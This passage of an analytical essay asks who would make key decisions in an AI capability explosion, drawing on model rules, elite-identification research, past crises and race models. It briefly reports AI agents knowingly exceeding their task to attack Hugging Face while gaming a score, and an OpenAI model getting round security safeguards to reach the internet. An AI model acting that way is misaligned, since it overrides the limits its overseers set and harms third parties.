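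Both documents rank the people who give a model instructions. In the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules come first, then instructions from the business that builds a product on the model, then the user's. *Claude's constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, generally gives most trust to Anthropic, then to businesses, then to users. But it tells Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. It also tells Claude not to undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct AI systems. If the people entitled to instruct Claude disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say, so the decision rests with whoever controls those processes.

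Very few people write these rules. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, is the main author of Claude's constitution, and Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher there, wrote significant parts. Christopher Olah and Jared Kaplan also contributed, and both vote in Founder LLC, the founders' holding company. Anthropic can rewrite the document at any time. In an explosion, changing a few sentences could matter more than replacing the chief executive, because the edit could affect millions of AI workers at once.

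Published rules do not determine how every model will behave. Claude's constitution covers the general-purpose models Anthropic offers widely, but not some models it trains for special purposes. Training may also fail to make a model follow the rules, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were exceeding their task. Governments may also want different rules, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.

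Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could publish key information about the AI systems they use, including the specifications, or require AI systems to follow the law. A model that refused unlawful orders could check a president or chief executive who no longer needed human staff to carry them out. But it would have to judge which orders were lawful, which can be hard even for lawyers, as with the order that took Claude Fable 5 offline. If millions of copies of a model gave the same answer about whether an order was lawful, the people who trained it would in effect have decided a question that courts should decide.

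### How much can people leave to later AI systems?

The argument for delegating more to AI systems is that they are fast and capable. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher, so the systems that create new dangers could help address them. In April 2026, Anthropic tried this on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best possible result. A team of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing power.

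If such results became common, people who insisted on doing all the safety research themselves would make the world less safe. A similar argument applies to some decisions. An AI system with a long record of good judgement might notice a danger sooner than a tired executive, and it would own no shares in the company. Leaders who refused such help might also fall behind rivals who accepted it.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought argue, against a common view, that people should not count on a superintelligent AI that shares their goals to solve all their other problems, because some of those problems will arise before it exists. For instance, a small group could use a less capable system to seize power, or somebody could develop a new weapon.

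Some solutions also work only if people start early. Countries may agree to share power while none of them knows who will lead, but a country that knew it would lead would have much less reason to agree. Slow institutions need years to reform, and early decisions set precedents. How much later AI systems help people will also depend on earlier choices, such as who has access to the systems and whether government rules allow officials to use them. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to build and test AI tools for better decision-making now, so that leaders have them when an explosion begins.

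Supporters of delegation can accept most of this, since they propose to rely only on systems that have passed thorough tests. But someone has to decide which tests are thorough enough, and a system can't be trusted to certify itself. Good test results also may not carry over to other settings. In Anthropic's experiment, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The agents in the Hugging Face incident worked extremely hard to get a good score by the wrong means. Good test results are most convincing for decisions that resemble the tests, and the key decisions in a capability explosion would be new.

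The argument for delegating a decision to AI systems is strong when people can check and reverse the result, as with choosing next week's experiments. It is weak for decisions about whom the models obey or how much power people keep to correct them, because a mistake could leave people unable to fix it. A company could reserve those decisions for named people, but they would still need an independent way to find out what the systems had changed. If they relied on summaries written by the same systems, they would be approving changes they couldn't check.

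## Can the decision-makers be identified in advance?

Past crises suggest that a careful observer can identify most of the important offices two years ahead and draw up a useful shortlist of people, but will often be wrong about who will hold the top position. This makes planning for a capability explosion harder for governments and researchers, who don't know who will still be in place when it happens. A company that reserved its gravest decisions for named people would have the same problem.

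Political scientists have argued since the 1950s about how to identify who really makes decisions. They list who holds office, ask insiders who has influence, or trace who got their way in actual decisions. Researchers designed all three methods to study power that people already have, so using them to predict who will have it adds another source of error.

### Listing the offices

*The Power Elite* (Mills, 1956) argued that the people at the top of America's government, corporations and armed forces made the decisions that mattered to the whole country. Mills, a sociologist, thought their power came from their positions and wrote that they would be powerless without them.

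If that is right, researchers can find the powerful by looking up who holds the top posts. Hoffmann-Lange (2018) describes this positional method in *Methods of Elite Identification*. Researchers decide roughly how many people to study, choose the sectors of society that matter, pick the leading organisations in each, and find out who runs them. A German team that did this in 1995 identified 3,941 people holding 4,587 posts.

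For AI, a short version of the list might have 26 people on it:

- the heads of the five American companies described earlier (5)
- Sundar Pichai, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who have power over Google DeepMind through Alphabet (3)
- the other founders who vote in Anthropic's Founder LLC (6)
- the US president, the secretaries of commerce and defence, the director of national intelligence and the director of the NSA (5)
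- the members of China's Politburo Standing Committee (7)

Anyone can compile such a list from public sources and keep it up to date. But it doesn't show how much influence each person has over a particular decision, or whether they would use it. It also leaves out influential people who hold no relevant post, such as David Sacks when he reportedly held up Trump's executive order. The compiler also has to decide where to stop, since adding every company director and Anthropic's trustees would more than double the list's length without making it clearer who matters.

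### Asking insiders

The sociologist Floyd Hunter tried to identify leaders by asking people who were likely to know who they were. In Atlanta in the early 1950s, he collected the names of local leaders from civic organisations and had a panel of judges pick the most influential. He concluded that a fairly small group of business leaders ran the city. For a national study published in 1959, he asked associations to each name five top leaders who were not elected or appointed officials, and they named nearly 500 people. Over several years of interviews, between 100 and 200 names kept coming up, and most of the 100 with the highest ratings knew each other.

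This reputational method can find powerful people who hold no office. Its main weakness is that insiders usually know only their own field, so a small panel may just report its members' impressions. Hoffmann-Lange thinks the method can work for a city but doubts that it works for a country, and finds Hunter's account of his national study too vague to trust. Hunter's work on Atlanta has held up better. Domhoff reports in *Power Structure Research and the Hope for Democracy* that later studies of the city supported Hunter's findings, and that in Dallas all three methods led to the same conclusion. Critics replied that these two southern cities were unusual.

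The nearest equivalent for AI is a survey of foreign policy experts by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses, which CFR collected between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Nearly 70% of respondents thought frontier AI companies would gain more political leverage from AI by 2035 than any other kind of nonstate actor. Brandt and Segal's shorter summary, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, adds that 75% expected nonstate actors to gain leverage over states.

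The wording of the questions does not support reading these results as a prediction that companies will make the decisions. In the questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, the alternatives to AI companies and large technology firms were armed groups, civil society and criminal networks, so respondents did not have to choose between companies and governments. Another question asked whether nonstate actors would gain leverage relative to states, but they could gain leverage and still have far less than states. The survey also asked only about types of organisation, not about individual people.

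The results also depend on the respondents, whom CFR recruited from its own members and a network of foreign policy institutes. Among those who gave personal details, 84% were based in North America, 41% were 65 or older, and 10% worked for AI labs or infrastructure companies. Such a group probably knows more about how presidents behave than about who inside a company could stop a training run. Of respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected the ability to build frontier AI to stay concentrated, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over. A younger panel would have given CFR a different picture of how many decision-makers there will be.

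A more useful survey would describe one decision, such as whether to pause a model that had begun to speed up its own company's research, and ask respondents who would have to agree to a pause. It would need a separate panel for each company and government, because few people have inside knowledge of more than one. The companies would have good reasons not to take part.

### Tracing decisions

The political scientist Robert Dahl thought that both approaches skipped the most important step, which was to show specific cases in which the supposed rulers got their way. In *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958), he complained that the claim that "they" run things can be worded so that it is almost impossible to disprove. If the mayor turns out not to control the city, a believer can say that the bankers control the mayor, and then that somebody else controls the bankers.

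He then looked for such cases in New Haven, Connecticut, by counting whose proposals succeeded and whose objections stopped other people's. He found 50 top leaders and 1,063 lesser ones. Only three of the 50 had got their way in more than one area of policy, and 27 had influenced only one decision. Different people seemed to decide different things in New Haven.

This decisional method is known to miss people whose influence prevents a decision from being made. If a mayor drops a plan because a powerful banker would oppose it, no decision takes place and the banker never appears in the records. The method can also overstate the power of a person who speaks for an absent superior. Its results depend heavily on which decisions the researcher picks, which is a bigger problem for a country because it makes far more kinds of decision than a city does.

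The method has a further drawback for prediction, which is that it only works on decisions that have already been made. In 2026, AI led to several decisions that resemble those an explosion would force. The table shows who got their way in seven of them, and whether a list of office-holders drawn up two years before each decision would have included the right name.

| Decision in 2026 | Who got their way | On a list from two years earlier? |
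|---|---|---|
| Refuse the Pentagon's terms for using Claude | Dario Amodei | Yes |
| Designate Anthropic a supply chain risk | Pete Hegseth, defence secretary | Office only |
| Put off Trump's executive order on AI | David Sacks, reportedly | No |
| Block foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5 | Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary | Office only |
| Attack Hugging Face | OpenAI's AI agents | No |
| Pause most AI research on code-breaking | The head of the NSA | Office only |
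| Delay Anthropic's next big training run | Dario Amodei | Yes |

The observer would have named the right office in five of the seven cases but the right person in only two, both of them company heads. The government officials had all changed after the 2024 election. Only Amodei appears more than once, which fits Dahl's finding that power is specialised. But these seven cases are prominent ones, not a random sample, and public fights are easier to count than private vetoes. If a company shelved a model because it expected a letter from Lutnick, outsiders might never know.

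### How far the methods disagree

The three methods can produce very different lists. Hoffmann-Lange describes a study of Indonesia that compared 1,178 office-holders with 815 people whose names often appeared together in newspapers. Only 22% of the office-holders were on the newspaper list. In a German city, people's reputation for power correlated only modestly (0.43) with how central they were in the local communication network.

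Researchers also tend to choose methods that suit what they already believe. Those who suspect that a small elite is in charge often ask insiders, and a small panel tends to name only a few people. A researcher who expects five chief executives to decide the future of AI could easily confirm that belief by asking their employees.

Combining the methods helps. In one study of the United States, Australia and West Germany, office-holders named the people they had dealt with on the national issue they had worked on most in the past year. Most of those people also held top posts, but a few did not. Another study, of American energy and health policy, found that the main participants were organisations, not individuals. Both results suggest starting with the offices and then looking for the few people who matter without holding one.

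### The atomic bomb, 1945

A harder historical test is to name the decision-makers before the decision comes up. In August 1943, hardly anyone could have tried to predict who would decide two years later whether to drop an atomic bomb, because the project was secret.

An insider would probably have started with a committee that, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, had been responsible for broad uranium policy since 1941. Its members were the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant, Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the army's chief of staff, George Marshall. The insider would have put President Roosevelt above them and added General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project.

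Five of these seven people, all but the president and vice president, still mattered in August 1945. Roosevelt made Harry Truman his surprise running mate in 1944 in place of Wallace, and died on 12 April 1945. Nobody would have had much reason to expect Truman to be a decision-maker. In June 1943, as a senator investigating military spending, he had started asking about land purchases in Washington State that were secretly for the project, but stopped when Stimson asked him to. The Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman* says he did not know the project existed until after he became president.

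Stimson and Groves gave Truman his first full briefing on 25 April. According to Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility*, it took no more than 45 minutes, although Groves had brought a 23-page memo. Truman kept interrupting and said he did not like to read papers.

In May, Stimson set up the Interim Committee to advise on the bomb. Bush and Conant joined it, as an insider might have guessed. But its most influential member was probably James Byrnes, a former senator who sat on it as Truman's personal representative, and nobody could have predicted his role without first predicting that Truman would be president. The committee also heard from people outside government. The Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records a meeting on 1 June with executives from companies including DuPont and Westinghouse. That day the committee recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible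 and without warning.

How wrong the insider would have been depends on which decision is meant. The Department of Energy describes the bombing as Truman's decision, made on the advice of Stimson and the committee. Groves later said that no formal presidential order had set a place and date, though he had an interest in making his own role look important. Wellerstein argues that Truman mistakenly believed the target was purely military. If so, people an insider could have named in 1943 did much to determine how the United States used the first bomb.

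Stopping the bombing was more clearly the president's decision. The insider's list left him out, although it contained many of the people who kept the project moving. On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported in a memo that another bomb would soon be ready. Marshall wrote on the memo that nobody was to release it over Japan without the president's express authority. Truman told his cabinet that afternoon that he had ordered a halt because he could not bear the thought of killing another 100,000 people.

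### The Cuban missile crisis, 1962

In October 1960, two years before the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States was about to hold a very close presidential election. An observer would have had roughly even odds of picking John F. Kennedy as the next president. An observer who guessed correctly still would not have known who most of his advisers would be.

When Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in October 1962, he gathered a small group to advise him. Six days later, *National Security Action Memorandum 196* (Kennedy, 1962) formally established it as the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, usually called ExComm, and listed its 12 members besides Kennedy by office. Existing law would have helped an observer predict five of the 12. The vice president and the secretaries of state and defence had legal seats on the National Security Council, and the chairman of the Joint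 Chiefs of Staff and the director of central intelligence advised it. Kennedy chose the other seven, including the Treasury secretary and his speechwriter, Ted Sorensen. He left out the head of the government's emergency planning office, who also had a legal seat on the council.

The names would have been much harder to predict. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, was an executive at Ford in October 1960 and became the company's president the day after the election. He accepted Kennedy's invitation to join the cabinet less than five weeks later, according to the Department of Defense. Kennedy had first offered the job to Robert Lovett, a former defence secretary, who declined and recommended McNamara, according to the Wilson Center. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, was a dean at Harvard in October 1960. Maxwell Taylor had retired from the army, and became chairman of the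 Joint Chiefs only two weeks before Kennedy heard about the missiles. The best guesses would have been Lyndon Johnson, who was Kennedy's running mate; Robert Kennedy, who ran his brother's campaign; and Sorensen.

Even the official list did not determine who attended. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council* names 11 people present on 23 October, the day after Kennedy signed his memorandum. Three of the 12 members, including the secretary of state, were absent, and a State Department official who was not on the list attended. CFR notes that the group also often consulted outside experts.

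### The bank rescues of 2008

The decision-makers in the 2008 financial crisis were much easier to predict. The officials who led the American response were Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve; Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary; and Timothy Geithner, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. All three were already in office in September 2006, as were President George W. Bush and Sheila Bair, who led the agency that insures bank deposits. Anyone who had asked then which officials would handle a banking crisis could have named all five.

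This was easier because no presidential election fell between the two dates and the Federal Reserve's leaders serve long terms that do not end with the president's. The Federal Reserve also already had emergency lending powers, so nobody needed to create a committee to use them.

The observer would still have missed some important vetoes. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers was about to fail, the British bank Barclays considered buying it, but British regulators would not waive the rules in time. Alistair Darling, who supported the regulators as British finance minister, had held a different job in September 2006. The House of Representatives then rejected a $700 billion rescue fund on 29 September 2008, and Congress approved it only after four days of pressure and changes.

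| Decision | Observer's date | Offices the observer would have got right | People the observer would have got right | Important people missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | August 1943 | President, secretary of war, army chief of staff | Stimson, Marshall, Bush, Conant and Groves, but only with secret knowledge | Truman, Byrnes |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | October 1960 | President and the main national security posts | Kennedy and a few people close to him, at even odds | McNamara, Bundy, Taylor |
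| Bank rescues, 2008 | September 2006 | Federal Reserve, Treasury, deposit insurer, president | Bernanke, Paulson, Geithner, Bair, Bush | Darling |

Three famous crises are weak evidence, and it is easy in hindsight to imagine an observer who looked in the right places. Still, observers could have predicted the heads of permanent organisations fairly well. They would have done badly with anyone whose position depended on an election, and worst with the people a new president happened to trust.

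### How long today's leaders might last

AI companies look more like the Federal Reserve of 2006 than the White House of 1960, because their leaders do not face elections. Those leaders can still resign, fall ill or lose their jobs. Suppose, for illustration, that each chief executive has a 10% chance of leaving in any given year. The chance that a particular one is still in post after three years is 0.9³, or about 73%. If departures are independent, the chance that everyone on a list of five is still in post is 0.73⁵, or about 21%. The list would therefore probably contain at least one mistake, though on average three or four of the names would still be right.

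The five companies had fewer leadership changes over the last three years than that estimate implies. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk led them in early November 2023 and again in autumn 2026, although Altman lost his job for five days in between. A 10% yearly risk of departure may be too high for Zuckerberg and Musk, who control the votes that could remove them. If the risk were 5% for everyone, the chance that all five stayed for three years would rise to 0.46. Departures may also not be independent, since an accident or a government takeover could remove several leaders at once.

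President Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, and the Constitution bars him from being elected again. Whether he would be in office for a capability explosion depends mostly on when AI research becomes fully automated. In October 2025, OpenAI published a goal of having a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. That goal is a starting point for estimating the timing, though a company's goal is not a neutral forecast.

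Treat the end of March 2028 as the date by which full automation is as likely as not, and assume that the chance of it arriving is the same in every month until it does. Assume also a 5% yearly chance that Trump, who is 80, leaves office early. Then the chance that full automation arrives while he is president is

P = h / (h + m) × (1 − e^(−(h + m)T))

where h is the yearly rate at which automation arrives (0.525), m is the yearly rate at which the president leaves early (0.051), and T is the time left in the term, counted from 5 December 2026 (2.13 years). The result is 0.64.

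But in the worked example based on Chan and colleagues' figures, progress becomes ten times as fast as today only about 17 months after full automation. For that to happen before Trump's term ends, full automation would have to arrive by about 20 August 2027. The table gives both chances for OpenAI's goal and for two later dates.

| Full automation as likely as not by | Trump in office when it arrives | Trump still in office when progress is ten times as fast |
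|---|---|---|
| March 2028 | 64% | 28% |
| End of 2029 | 36% | 13% |
| End of 2031 | 24% | 8% |

So even if OpenAI met its goal exactly, Trump would probably be president for the early decisions, such as how the government responds when a company first reports that its research is speeding up. His successor would have been in office for about seven months when progress reached ten times today's pace. The most dangerous decisions could fall to a new president with little experience of the subject, as they fell to Truman in 1945. It is less certain who would lead China, because Xi's current term as party leader ends at the congress due in 2027, though he could well get another.

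### Offices, shortlists and names

An observer also has to guess which company will be in front. Suppose the observer gives one company a 50% chance of leading in March 2028. With the same assumptions about departures, the chance that it leads, that its present head is still in charge and that Trump is still president is 0.5 × 0.87 × 0.93, or about 40%. If the observer instead names the heads of three companies that together have an 85% chance of including the leader, the chance that one of them is running the leading company while Trump is still president rises to 69%, so a shortlist is worth making even when a single prediction is not.

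A shortlist of three to five company heads is reasonable for the next year or two, with Anthropic's other founders and Alphabet's controlling shareholders behind them. For the US government, naming offices is safer than naming individuals: the president, the commerce and defence secretaries, and the heads of the intelligence agencies. In China, outsiders can name the top leader but have much less idea who would bring him the question. Predicting a single person makes sense only for a specific, near-term decision, such as whether Anthropic extends its present delay.

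Secrecy can make even a good shortlist useless. In 1943, a senator with the power to investigate military contracts could not find out what the government was building on the land he was asking about. Similarly, if an AI company ran a secret project, outsiders might correctly list the chief executive but not know that the person running the project mattered more than most of the board. Asking the company's staff would not help much, since most of them would not know either.

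The membership of an improvised committee is hard to predict because a leader can appoint anyone. Trump's Super Intelligence Force includes the government's personnel director, whom few observers would have expected to handle an AI crisis. In an emergency, Trump might add company executives, as the Interim Committee brought in industrialists in 1945.

The membership of such committees is partly predictable, because leaders tend to turn to people they already trust. Truman sent Byrnes to the Interim Committee, Kennedy put his brother on ExComm, and Trump reportedly listened to Sacks after Sacks had left his post. An observer could improve a list of offices by adding the two or three people each leader is known to call in a crisis. Nobody can add those names for the next American president before the election of November 2028.

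## How much does it matter who decides?

Forecasters cannot name the next president's advisers, but this would matter little if every president, with any advisers, would make the same choices. Historians use examples to debate how much the leader matters, but these settle little because nobody can rerun a crisis with someone else in charge. Economists have partly got around this problem by studying what happens when leaders die or fall ill.

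### Deaths in office and hospital stays

Ordinary changes of leader are poor evidence of how much leaders affect the economy, because the economy also affects when leaders change. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* cites research showing that coups are less likely when growth is good and that US presidents are less likely to win re-election in a recession. Leaders' deaths from heart attacks or plane crashes are better evidence because they usually have nothing to do with the economy.

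Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, used this fact to isolate the effect of national leaders since the Second World War. They found 57 leaders who had died in office from natural causes or accidents and whose countries had adequate growth data, and compared average growth in the five years before and after each death. If leaders made no difference, growth should have changed no more around these deaths than at other times, but it changed more. Replacing a leader with one who is one standard deviation better raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, enough to make an economy that would have grown by 22% over a decade grow by 41% instead. The effect was strongest in autocracies, where leaders face fewer constraints, and they found no clear effect in democracies.

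This result does not help much in judging a particular leader. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated the contributions of individual leaders and found few that were statistically distinguishable from zero. So it may matter a great deal who makes the key decisions in a capability explosion even if nobody can tell beforehand who would make them well.

Studies of companies also suggest that it matters who is in charge. In *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) used data on 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012 to study what happened when a chief executive went into hospital. The same person ran the firm before and after, so the results cannot simply reflect good firms hiring good managers. Profitability and investment changed significantly while the chief executive was in hospital, but hospital stays by other senior executives had no similar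 effect. An earlier version of the study (Bennedsen et al., 2010) linked the deaths of chief executives, or of their close relatives, to worse firm performance, but found no such link for the deaths of board members.

The effects were larger in firms that were growing, depended on highly skilled staff or had younger chief executives. AI companies have at least the first two features. But the Danish firms were small and medium-sized (INSEAD, 2020), and a chief executive's absence probably disrupts daily work more in a small firm than in a large one.

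A chief executive's influence can also harm the company. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2024), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, studied how share prices reacted when chief executives died, and concluded that many had been reducing the value of their companies. Share prices tended to rise when older chief executives died.

None of these researchers studied single decisions. Growth and profit reflect thousands of choices over several years. A person could have a large effect on them and still do what anyone else would have done in an emergency, or have little effect on them and still make an unusual choice in one. The finding about autocracies probably applies best here, because it has a simple explanation: people with fewer checks on them can act on more of their own preferences.

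### Leaders whom nobody vetted

In *Indispensable* (2012), the political scientist Gautam Mukunda argues that most institutions watch candidates for years and reject those who behave unusually. The remaining candidates would act much alike, so it matters little which of them gets the job. Leaders who skip most of this process vary far more. When Mukunda compared US presidents, he found that those with little experience in high office clustered near the top and bottom of historians' rankings.

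Mukunda measures a leader's effect by comparing what the leader did with what the most likely alternative would have done. For example, Abraham Lincoln had served a single term in Congress when he won the Republican nomination in 1860. His main rival, William Seward, was a senator and former governor. In the spring of 1861, Seward advised giving up Fort Sumter, a federal fort in Charleston harbour, South Carolina, to avoid provoking the southern states that had left the Union. Lincoln sent supplies to the fort, the South attacked, and the Civil War began.

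Most of the people who might make the key decisions about AI have had little vetting in Mukunda's sense.

| Decision-maker | Route to the position | Vetting beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Led research at OpenAI, then co-founded Anthropic | Little |
| Sam Altman | Co-founded OpenAI and later became chief executive | Little |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk | Founded their companies | Almost none |
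| Demis Hassabis | Founded DeepMind and sold it to Google in 2014 | Some, as a Google executive |
| Sundar Pichai | Rose through Google for 11 years | Heavy |
| Donald Trump | Held no public office before his first term | Little |
| Xi Jinping | Held party and government posts for 30 years | Heavy |

If Mukunda is right, the founders will probably make unusual choices, good or bad, and a replacement may not act like them. A successor promoted from inside after ten years would probably be more conventional. Xi is a harder case because the party vetted him for decades, but hardly anyone can check him now. Vetting only shows what candidates reveal while they still want the job, so a cautious official may behave quite differently once he reaches the top and no longer needs anyone's approval.

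Mukunda's theory is about people, but companies also vet AI systems, using tests that last weeks or months instead of decades. An odd trait that got past these tests would appear in every copy of the system, so the copies would not balance each other out as a thousand different employees might.

### A race that limits caution

Who decides may matter little, because competition could force very different people to make the same choice. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

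Several teams try to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has an ability c, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity and ranges from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

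Suppose all the teams know that the front-runner's ability exceeds the runner-up's by Δ. The runner-up can still win, but only by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the front-runner's level. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the front-runner win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore holds back only if

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

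So Δ/e is the most caution the front-runner can take. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, it can take only a fifth of the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, it can take half the precautions with the same lead. If the lead also doubles to 0.4, it can take all of them.

The e in this formula is the runner-up's. However conscientious the front-runner's managers are, they cannot exceed the limit without losing to a less careful team. This is the purest form of the structural argument, because only the runner-up's character matters.

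More competitors raise the chance of disaster by shrinking the typical gap between the best two. If abilities range from 0 to 1 and enmity is complete, the average chance of disaster is two in three with two teams and five in six with five. Information about the teams' abilities also raises the chance, which surprised the researchers. With two teams, the chance falls to one in two if neither knows its own ability or its rival's, because a team that doesn't know it is slightly behind has less reason to gamble.

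These numbers depend on strong assumptions: one team wins everything, each team chooses its safety level once, teams cannot negotiate or make binding promises, no government oversees them, and every precaution slows a team down. The last assumption is often true, but better security can also protect a lead by preventing theft.

Armstrong and his co-authors also assume that one team's ability doesn't depend on another's, but in practice followers learn from the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the leading American companies' advantage in computing power should put them about 13 months ahead of China. Chinese companies make up roughly half of that gap through distillation. Distillation would help them less if American progress slowed, so ChinaTalk concludes that a slowdown would erase a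 sizable part of the lead but probably not all of it. A leader whose rivals copy it therefore has more room for caution than the formula implies.

Character can also affect enmity itself. A reader replying to StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* imagines a company head who sees an 80% chance that things go well if his company builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if anyone else does. That person would expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely. But the heads of three companies could each believe this about themselves, and all three would then race, even though at least two of them would have to be wrong. A leader who thought a rival was nearly as trustworthy would have less reason to race, so personal trust between a few chief executives might matter more than how cautious each of them is.

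Commercial incentives add pressure that is missing from the model. Amodei acknowledged in September 2026 that they can drive a race to the bottom. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned", and points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. That is a fair criticism of relying on good intentions, but it doesn't show that every chief executive would yield equally to the pressure.

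### If AI spreads slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that a small group would decide much. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Adoption is slow, especially where mistakes can kill, because firms have to reorganise, workers have to learn, and regulators have to be satisfied. Factory owners needed decades to gain much from electricity because they first had to redesign their factories around electric motors. If AI spreads in the same way, hospitals, banks, courts and ministries will make thousands of separate decisions about it, and most bad ones can be corrected before they do lasting damage.

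Many people now hold a version of this view while still expecting very capable AI soon. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that much of the disagreement about AI risk comes from people who expect human-level AI within a few years but think it will take far longer to transform the physical world. Cotra suggests imagining that AI could do all the intellectual work in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and estimating how many years of progress at the old pace those fields would make in one calendar year. Someone who estimates two years has much less reason to worry about who runs OpenAI than someone who estimates fifty.

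Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that adoption will be slow in much of the economy. But an AI company can use its own model for research without waiting for anyone else to adopt it, and Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code. Cyberattacks don't depend on wide adoption either, as Hugging Face's experience showed. Slow adoption would spread out decisions about how society uses AI, but it would do much less to spread out decisions about whether to hand research over to AI or whom the models obey. A few people could make those decisions before other institutions had time to react.

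### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had decided to hold the next generation of models to a higher standard than it could yet meet, and wanted time to better secure its model weights and reduce the risk of misalignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

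This looks like a clear case of a company's leaders making a difference, and it is one of the few where forecasters have tried to measure how much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used modelling to estimate that a 42-day delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

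The main reason is that Anthropic delayed one stage of training but continued its research. Staff and AI systems can keep improving their methods, so a run that starts in January should produce a better model than it would have in November.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Lifland thinks this could matter more if the company kept it up throughout an explosion. The wait would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model of AI progress and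 finds that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are short because researchers carry on with the best AI model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse. All these figures come from one model of AI progress, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

If the estimates are roughly right, they also weaken the structural argument. A company that can postpone a big training run by six weeks and lose only a few days of progress has more room for caution than talk of a desperate race suggests. Its leaders can choose whether to take that precaution, because rivals' progress does not force them to refuse it.

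The estimate of two to three days does not include any change in rivals' behaviour. Amodei hopes to start a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy responsible practices. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do so. Similarly, Alberto reports that after Amodei said in September that Anthropic would admit independent evaluators, Altman soon committed OpenAI to doing the same.

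Imitation can also do harm. thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic leads rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices, and adds that the evaluators have not received the full access the companies promised. Even if every rival copied the six-week delay exactly, dangerous capabilities would probably arrive only days later. Imitation would matter much more if the delay made it easier for other companies to accept a long waiting period, or for Congress to impose one.

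The estimate also does not measure what Anthropic does with the time. The delay would be worth far more than three days if six weeks of security work prevented a theft that would have saved a rival months of research, and less if the work achieved little. Outsiders cannot easily tell which is true, or even how much the company gave up. One reader replying to StanislavKrym wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Tech Trenches notes that the company kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November, and that its shares rose about 7% on the day the delay became news. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is little evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

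Mukunda would want to compare what Amodei did with what someone else would have done in his place. OpenAI provides a rough comparison. In September it paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it paused without knowing what standards other companies were applying. So two companies under different leaders both slowed down within three months, though OpenAI was responding to an incident and Anthropic says it acted without one.

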